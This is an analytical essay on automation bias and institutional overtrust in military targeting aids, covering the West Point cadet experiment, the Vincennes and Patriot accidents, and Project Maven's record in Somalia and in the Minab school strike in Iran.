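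Both are habits of individuals. An institution's trust in a system consists of its decisions about how much to spend, how many people to assign to check the output, and which doubts to pass on to commanders. That trust can be misplaced even if every operator is careful. Suppose a headquarters lets a single analyst approve target nominations because the software did well in a trial on clear daylight images. The analyst checks each one as thoroughly as the rules and the time allow. If the software does much worse on trucks under trees, the headquarters has trusted it too much, even though the analyst has shown no bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing the problem to leaders' decisions rather than operator bias when procedures tell staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

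### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether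 its advice was right.

| How often participants changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets' answers hardly depended on whether the adviser was a machine, but they changed them nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested. Both factors made almost no difference to the public. The overall rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% and 23%, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the absolute figures.

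Kahn and colleagues also measured how often participants switched to a wrong answer. They used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

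Kahn and colleagues measured almost equal algorithm aversion in the two groups, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, but that conclusion looks shaky because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis has 516. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

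The finding on automation bias is better supported, but it has limits. The cadets were students whose only stake was a tiny course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. The two samples were taken three years apart, though Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. In practice the public got only 52% right, barely better than guessing between two answers, which gave them more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but knowledge of AI did not predict errors after they controlled for group. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always gave an answer before receiving any advice.

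### What a claim of testing is worth

The researchers decided whether the advice was right without regard to the label, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, on average, than the one still in testing. The cadets could not have known this, and outside a laboratory it makes sense to prefer an adviser that someone has tested. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but when users base their trust on claimed testing, their calibration depends on how accurate the claim is.

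The Air Force's experimental recognition program reported 90% confidence on data from a new sensor but was right about 25% of the time. A lieutenant who took a report of good results from the first sensor seriously, as the cadets did, would trust the program more than one who ignored the report, and would be further from the truth. More training in how to use test results would not help, because the fault is in what the institution told its users.

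Some tasks are also much harder to test than others. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) considers reliability tests reasonable for a classifier that labels enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check whether a label was right and retrain the model. These tests are much less suitable for software that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan. A plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or work even though it rested on a chance correlation. An officer who reads that such a program was "tested" should therefore ask what the testers compared it with.

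Pfaff recommends that commanders judge whether the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, and judge again as conditions change. This approach gives proper weight to the people who use the software. But it doesn't produce an error rate, and headquarters staff who already like their system could easily persuade themselves that the fit is good.

### Surveys of the public, officers and Israeli personnel

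The 702 members of the public came from an experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that experiment to study the effect of knowing about AI. The predicted chance that a person would change an answer on an AI's advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know.

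If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff rely on AI more before deeper training made them rely on it less. But the percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than bias. The results for the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

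Senior officers do not seem to trust AI systems easily. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read descriptions of nine invented AI systems used in a war against a major power and rated their trust in each one. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the AI system | Average trust |
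|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a human | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

International regulation also raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 trainee officers and described the results in an article for the Modern War Institute. The trainees trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

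Both groups read a figure for each system's precision. In real operations, they would have to get that figure from a developer, a test office or a commander. Lushenko also cites research on trust "by proxy", in which people trust an AI after watching others rely on it, and suggests this effect may be powerful in armed forces, where leaders shape what subordinates think is normal. For example, an officer could trust a system mainly because a respected colonel uses it.

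Israeli personnel were warier of AI than fears about automation bias would suggest. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and ran two experiments with 2,015 people, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many bystanders would die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on one study.

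Approving fewer AI-supported strikes is algorithm aversion only if the AI was at least as reliable as the human officers. Extra detail that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic explanations made misplaced trust more likely among people who knew little about AI.

These results are consistent with the accounts of officers who described approving Lavender's targets in seconds, because people who are cautious in a survey may still approve quickly if their unit expects it. The experiments tested how individuals respond when a researcher asks for their judgment. The officers were working in a war whose commanders wanted more targets, under rules that had cut the required human confirmation from two sources to one.

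### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system, a network of radar and computers, had good data on the airliner. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, citing leaks of the official inquiry, similarly reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers.

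The Navy's own history, Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, suggests that the computer contributed to the error. According to this account, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number he was using for the approaching aircraft, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was accurate but described a US Navy jet, because the computer had reassigned 4474 to that jet and now listed the airliner as 4131. The crew did act against correct data, but the way the system numbered its tracks made the data easy to miss.

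A second captain trusted Aegis too much. David Carlson, commanding the nearby USS *Sides*, saw the contact climbing steadily, noticed no radar emissions from an F-14 fighter and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had a better picture. He deferred to the reputation of Aegis rather than to any output from it, and the crew never heard the independent opinion that might have corrected their mistake.

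Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 22 March, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a crew acted on the computer's recommendation and fired at a British Tornado jet that they took for an Iraqi missile homing on their radar. Both men aboard died. A Patriot battery later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the main phase of the war, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

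Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate, and the same two mistakes can look very different depending on how a report counts them. If friendly aircraft had passed within range of the batteries 20,000 times, an invented figure, the system would have wrongly shot down one in 10,000 of them. An army could report that rate accurately and still badly mislead its readers, because enemy missiles were so rare that nearly one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft.

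The causes of the Patriot losses are disputed. The British blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, which also mentions an unofficial account in which Patriot misidentified the jet. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, finds a complex mix of human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes his view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Horowitz and Kahn add that the Army's established practice was to use the automatic settings by default. A crew that followed this practice was acting on the institution's trust in the system as much as its own. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot and Aegis to study bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures.

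Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the choices procurement officials and contractors made in buying and designing the software were central to both accidents. In Patriot's case, Ding argues, the Army's users and the software's makers had too little contact during development. If so, "crew error" describes only the last step of a failure that began years earlier.

Crews needed to know which outputs were reliable and under what conditions, and only the institutions that tested and maintained the systems could have told them. No general instruction about trust would have prevented both accidents, because an order to believe the computer might have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado.

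### Grading one's own work

The organisation that runs a targeting system usually also reports how well it works. In Vietnam, American advisers graded the hamlets they were assigned to help. When their grades differed sharply from the villagers' answers, the advisers were nearly always more optimistic. The villagers' answers could also be wrong, but random error alone would have produced differences in both directions. The Air Force likewise kept its own count of the trucks it destroyed in Laos.

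Investigations after accidents can have the same weakness. The Navy's *Vincennes* inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found human error and put almost no blame on Aegis. There is good evidence that the crew did misread the data, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also ordered changes to the displays, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But the finding had little consequence for the system or its operators. Nobody faced discipline, and a memorandum attached to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew the one administrative censure it mentions.

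There seems to be no public comparison of a force's own scores for AI targeting with an outsider's. The worry rests on older cases and on the obvious interests of those involved. Companies have interests too. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the "red lines" AI firms advertise, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set a very low bar and draw attention away from the decision support tools the same firms are helping to build.

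### Secrecy

Secrecy prevents outside critics from correcting a targeting system's figures. The NSA's slides on SKYNET date from 2012, but outside statisticians could not question the system's use of seven known couriers until the leaked slides were published in 2015. Downey argues in an article that the development of algorithmic warfare has been largely opaque, without matching political oversight or legal accountability. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it does not establish that secret programmes make more errors than open ones.

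Armed forces also have good reason to hide how their systems work, since an opponent who knows what a classifier looks for can repaint its trucks to avoid detection. This is a much stronger reason to hide the methods than to hide the error rate. It also does not justify keeping information from the force's own commanders. Israeli intelligence reports, for example, did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

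### Careers and budgets

People whose promotion or funding depends on a system have less reason to look for its faults. The clearest evidence is still the body count in Vietnam, where high numbers brought medals and promotions. Time's report suggests the same pressure existed over Aegis, since naval leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would also harm the controversial system. The Navy therefore had something to lose if the inquiry faulted Aegis, though this does not prove that its leaders influenced the inquiry.

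Career incentives can also make officers too sceptical of new technology. Lushenko notes that military organisations tend to be conservative about it, especially when it threatens established missions. Most senior officers disliked McNamara's barrier before it was built. These incentives probably change once a programme has a budget, a staff and a commander. In late 1971 the Air Force was planning a larger role for Task Force Alpha, despite the weaknesses that the unit's own staff reported that year.

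Political approval may also increase trust in targeting systems by spreading the blame for failures. Officers in Lushenko's survey who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology somewhat more, though the statistical evidence for this link is weak. Lushenko suggests that approval may help shield commanders when things go wrong. No source here documents an officer whose promotion depended on an AI system's results.

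### Less time to check, and fewer errors found

Jesse Crifasi, in the Modern War Institute's collection, lists time as the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting. Pfaff explains that speed is attractive because it is easy to measure whether a decision was faster but hard to measure whether it was better. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that the opportunity for real deliberation shrinks when success becomes associated with the speed and scale of targeting.

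This can happen without any automation bias. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes a day. They can spend 30 minutes on each of 160 target nominations, but less than ten on each of 500. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, a half-hour check catches 80% of the errors, and a ten-minute check catches 30%.

| Nominations a day | Wrong nominations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
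| 160 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 500 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

About eleven times as many errors get through, even though the software is as accurate as before and the reviewers work just as hard. These figures are invented. Software that gathers the right evidence for the reviewer could make a ten-minute check as good as a half-hour one, but a force would have to measure that before relying on it. Cutting the number of reviewers has the same effect as increasing nominations, which is why the staffing cuts before the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran, matter.

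A good record can lead people to check a system's output less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which participants made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Pfaff draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

When an institution cuts its review staff, it can mistake finding fewer errors for making fewer. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,000 of a month's target nominations and find 50 errors. Headquarters considers this good enough to cut the number of reviewers, and those who remain examine a random 100 nominations a month. They find five errors. The error rate in the sample is still 5%, but a monthly report that lists "errors found" will show a fall from 50 to five, and headquarters may take that as a reason to cut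 the reviewers again.

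## What is known about Maven in Somalia and Iran

The figures American officials have released about Maven mostly concern speed and staffing. Evidence about its mistakes comes largely from outsiders, who have counted air strikes in Somalia and reconstructed how a missile hit a school in Iran.

### From drone video to target recommendations

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could search drone video. Contractors trained this computer vision software to mark people and vehicles, at first using thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over the project, and Palantir took its place.

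Palantir's Maven Smart System put the results on a single display. It combines drone video, radar, satellite pictures and text to speed up decisions about targets, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars. By early 2026 the system also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that March, in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but American forces reportedly kept using Claude in Iran.

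Computer vision can misidentify an object in current video, such as by mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher. The Maven Smart System also draws on stored intelligence, so it can recommend a building as a target because an old record describes it wrongly, even when the cameras show the building clearly.

A commander still decides whether to strike. Under American doctrine, commanders set the priority of each target and must distinguish military from civilian objects, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains. They can also request "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a proposed target.

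The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Ukraine received a basic version after Russia invaded in 2022, and Maven is now available to every American military service and combatant command. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

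### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, made the best-known claim for Maven when he said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using Maven and Palantir's software, had done better than the roughly 2,000 people who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". That figure includes rejected targets, so it is not a rate of strikes.

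Twenty people sharing 1,000 decisions an hour would have 72 seconds for each. Whitworth did not say that the Fort Bragg team works at that pace. Doing better could mean working faster or covering more targets rather than choosing them more accurately. Computers and communications also improved in the two decades between the two teams, so Maven may not account for the whole difference. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the benefit of the algorithms to speed.

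The public figures on accuracy are much less impressive. According to Manson, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Airwars gives a similar figure for deserts, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and notes that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause trouble. The models have presumably improved since. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous here. A figure of 30% could mean that the software misses 70% of trucks, so its users need other ways of finding them, or that 70% of the objects it marks as trucks are something else, so users need to check every mark before anyone fires.

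### Strikes that nobody can trace to the software

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

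When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described, even though officials had credited AI with a whole night of strikes.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to select the target. Without records of that technology, even the Pentagon could not calculate an error rate for strikes that Maven supported. In 2025 Whitworth's agency created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help only if it stayed with the information through to the record of the strike.

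Maven's role is clearer in an earlier case. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

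If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was judging it a threat. A more sensitive detector can increase the danger to bystanders, because it shows commanders more vehicles whose occupants nobody has identified.

### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records of American strikes in Somalia for the two years before and two years after Maven's arrival there in December 2017. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the third row, which is calculated from the first two.

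| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

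153 × 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 60

On that reckoning, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the risk increased, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly a quarter of the time, assuming the strikes were independent.

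### Looser rules and uncertain records

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia by designating parts of the country an area of "active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. For most of the Obama years, American forces also could not attack suspected members of the insurgent group al-Shabaab unless they threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive allowed strikes on anyone judged to be a member and required less coordination beforehand between the military and intelligence agencies. More junior commanders could approve strikes, and the military made greater use of private contractors.

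These changes alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike, but Maven may also have contributed. The looser rules let commanders attack more people, and Maven was meant to find more targets faster. It may have supplied nominations that the old rules would have blocked.

Strike counts from the nine months between the two changes could help separate their effects, because forces in Somalia were then working under the looser rules but without Maven. If strikes had already become much more frequent by the autumn of 2017, the looser rules would better explain most of the rise. The two-year totals can't show whether this happened, because the total for the period before Maven combines those nine months with 15 months under the old rules.

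Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so part of the increase may come from a change in who was counting. An article on Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria for inclusion can lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, but also notes that the US has a history of passing off its covert strikes as the work of others.

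The civilian death count depends heavily on which strikes are included. The new analysis gives at least 104 civilian deaths in four years (25 + 79). *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, so its minimum for almost two decades is below the new minimum for four years. This is probably because the earlier range covers only declared or likely US strikes, while the new analysis also includes alleged ones.

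By February 2020, Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, had acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Experts had told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards might be one reason the military killed civilians and counted them as combatants.

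The Intercept's 2026 article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir answered that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the Somali figures. Shabibi is cautious, noting that other things also changed in 2017 and that the Pentagon has not said which strikes used AI. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is fair. The data also do not rule out that Maven made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made each strike more dangerous.

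### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. The Decoder, drawing on earlier press reports, writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the number of targets hit passed 3,000 within days. According to Airwars' analysis, the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

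"Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, ranked a target humans had proposed, or displayed the map on which somebody planned the attack. The 13,500 is therefore not a count of targets that AI chose. With that many strikes, even a process that hit the wrong place only once in 1,000 strikes would have done so 13 or 14 times.

The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare sites in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, denied that American munitions were connected to the damage at any of these sites except the school in Minab (Airwars, 2026).

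### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite pictures showing at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, and video of an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the buildings nearby.

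The reported death toll has fallen since March. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put it at 175 or more on 11 March, and *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, put it at 165 or more two weeks later. The Airwars (2026) incident record, updated in October, lists at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

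### How an old record survived

The school had once been part of the military compound. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that satellite images show a wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. A neighbouring clinic got its own wall in 2022 or 2023. Within days of the strike, an analyst Brumfiel interviewed suggested that American planners had not updated the target.

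On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Middle East Eye reported that, according to people briefed on the inquiry, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. All these sources were anonymous. The White House said only that the investigation was continuing, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

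The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry, which still classified it as a naval facility.

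That official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on entries typed by hand. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

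The dates suggest that the strike had a cause other than old pictures, which accounts often blame. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had gone up by 2016. If both dates are right, the imagery already showed a building cut off from the base, and newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had looked at them and changed the label.

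The school also had a website and years of other material online, which a search for the address might have revealed. The Pentagon declined to comment on this.

### Database, staff or software

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security noted that in March investigators had reportedly been considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, and that officials thought the AI explanation was unlikely. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

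These accounts can all be true. If the database listed the building as a naval facility, software that read the entry could recommend the building as a target without making an error of its own. The danger would then be that an officer treated the entry and the recommendation as two independent sources, when the recommendation only repeated the entry.

It is not publicly known whether anyone made that mistake. Blaming automation bias would require evidence of how officers used Maven's output, for example that they skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting of this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. If vetters examined the target but consulted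 only the official database, they would probably have approved it.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, put the responsibility on people, telling the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

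The Pentagon had also been cutting the staff who protect civilians. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian protection team shrank from ten people to one. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, denied that only one person was assigned to the team but would not give a number, according to TribLIVE.

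A former Pentagon official told the same outlet that work to update the no-strike lists had stopped under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The error predates the cuts, since the analyst's note went astray in 2019, but the cuts may have removed a last chance to catch it.

The evidence for each part of this account varies widely in quality:

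| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| The school had a public website | Pages anyone could find |
| An American missile hit the school | Images and video, plus unnamed officials describing the preliminary inquiry |
| Central Command used outdated data | Unnamed people briefed on the inquiry |
| A 2019 note never reached commanders | Press account of the unpublished inquiry |
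| Maven recommended the site | Press report; the inquiry is unpublished |
| A human made the final decision | Petraeus's stated belief, and normal doctrine |

### The official position and the UN finding

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence for this. By June the government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. In late October the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its inquiry, although a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

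The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a stronger conclusion than that the Americans made a mistake. A database error neither proves nor rules out a war crime, because the strike's legality also depends on what the attackers did to verify the target. The public record has the least information on that point.

### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB and MARS, did not directly address their flaws and said its analysts' work was thorough.

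Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This is a sensible idea for a building like the school in Minab, because the software would use information from outside the military's records and so could flag a wrong entry that every internal system repeated. A language model that summarised the same entry would only make the mistake look better supported.

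Someone also has to investigate each mismatch. If the comparison had flagged only one in 20 of the roughly 1,000 targets suggested on the first day of the war, Central Command would have had about 50 sites to examine before the missiles were launched.

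## Does the past record predict failure for AI decision support?

By using more AI to check its intelligence, Central Command is relying on new technology to prevent an old kind of mistake. The history of earlier programmes gives some reason for doubt. The argument from history has four premises:

1. Armed forces trusted earlier data-driven targeting programmes more than their accuracy justified.
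2. Crude technology was only part of the reason. Commanders seldom learned what their strikes had hit, units graded their own work, and opponents adapted.
3. Those conditions still hold for AI decision support.
4. Nothing new about AI decision support makes up for them.

If all four are true, armed forces will probably trust AI decision support too much as well.

In The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology and former US Navy intelligence officer, counts Igloo White among the forerunners of today's systems. But he thinks such systems succeed or fail mainly because of the organisations that use them. His view fits the argument that crude technology was only part of Igloo White's problem, but it also means a well-run organisation could avoid the old failures.

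Arquilla places the AI-aided bombing of Iran in a line of air campaigns, including Korea and Vietnam, that did not win wars on their own. Bombing could fail to make Tehran give in even if every target was correctly identified, so this strategic argument does little to support a prediction about overconfidence.

### Which programmes people remember

Failed programmes tend to leave a larger public record than successful ones, because they lead to inquiries, leaks and lawsuits. Suppose armed forces have run 100 targeting programmes, 20 of them overconfident. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only five of the other 80, three-quarters of the programmes they cover will be overconfident, although only a fifth of all the programmes were.

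Those figures are invented, and secrecy can also hide failures, so nobody knows whether the known cases failed more or less often than the rest, or by how much. But any test of the argument has to include programmes that worked, and one of the best examples operated from the same Thai air base as Igloo White.

### How Teaball warned pilots

In June and July 1972, US Air Force F-4 Phantoms shot down eight MiGs over North Vietnam, but 13 F-4s were lost, according to *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins 2019). MiG-21s, guided by ground controllers, flew in low, climbed behind an American formation and made a single fast pass. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* notes that the crews they shot down rarely saw them coming. American radar covered the area around Hanoi poorly, especially at low altitude.

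The NSA, which later built SKYNET, had a way to fill the gap. North Vietnamese radar operators radioed the bearing and distance of their own MiGs, and American linguists at Nakhon Phanom could listen through a U-2 spy plane. *TEABALL*, an account by an NSA officer who helped design the system, describes these reports as extremely accurate and timely.

Delmar Lang of the NSA had built a similar warning system in the Korean War and offered to do it again. Air Force and NSA leaders repeatedly refused. They did not want to pass secret intercepts to pilots, partly because frequent warnings might reveal that the Americans were listening. In this case, the leaders made too little use of a good source.

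Heavy losses changed their minds. On 15 July a small team replayed tapes of the previous day's MiG attack to see whether a controller could have used the information in time. The controllers who took part thought one could have. Two weeks later Teaball began operating in an 11-by-17-foot van with a line to Task Force Alpha's radio room.

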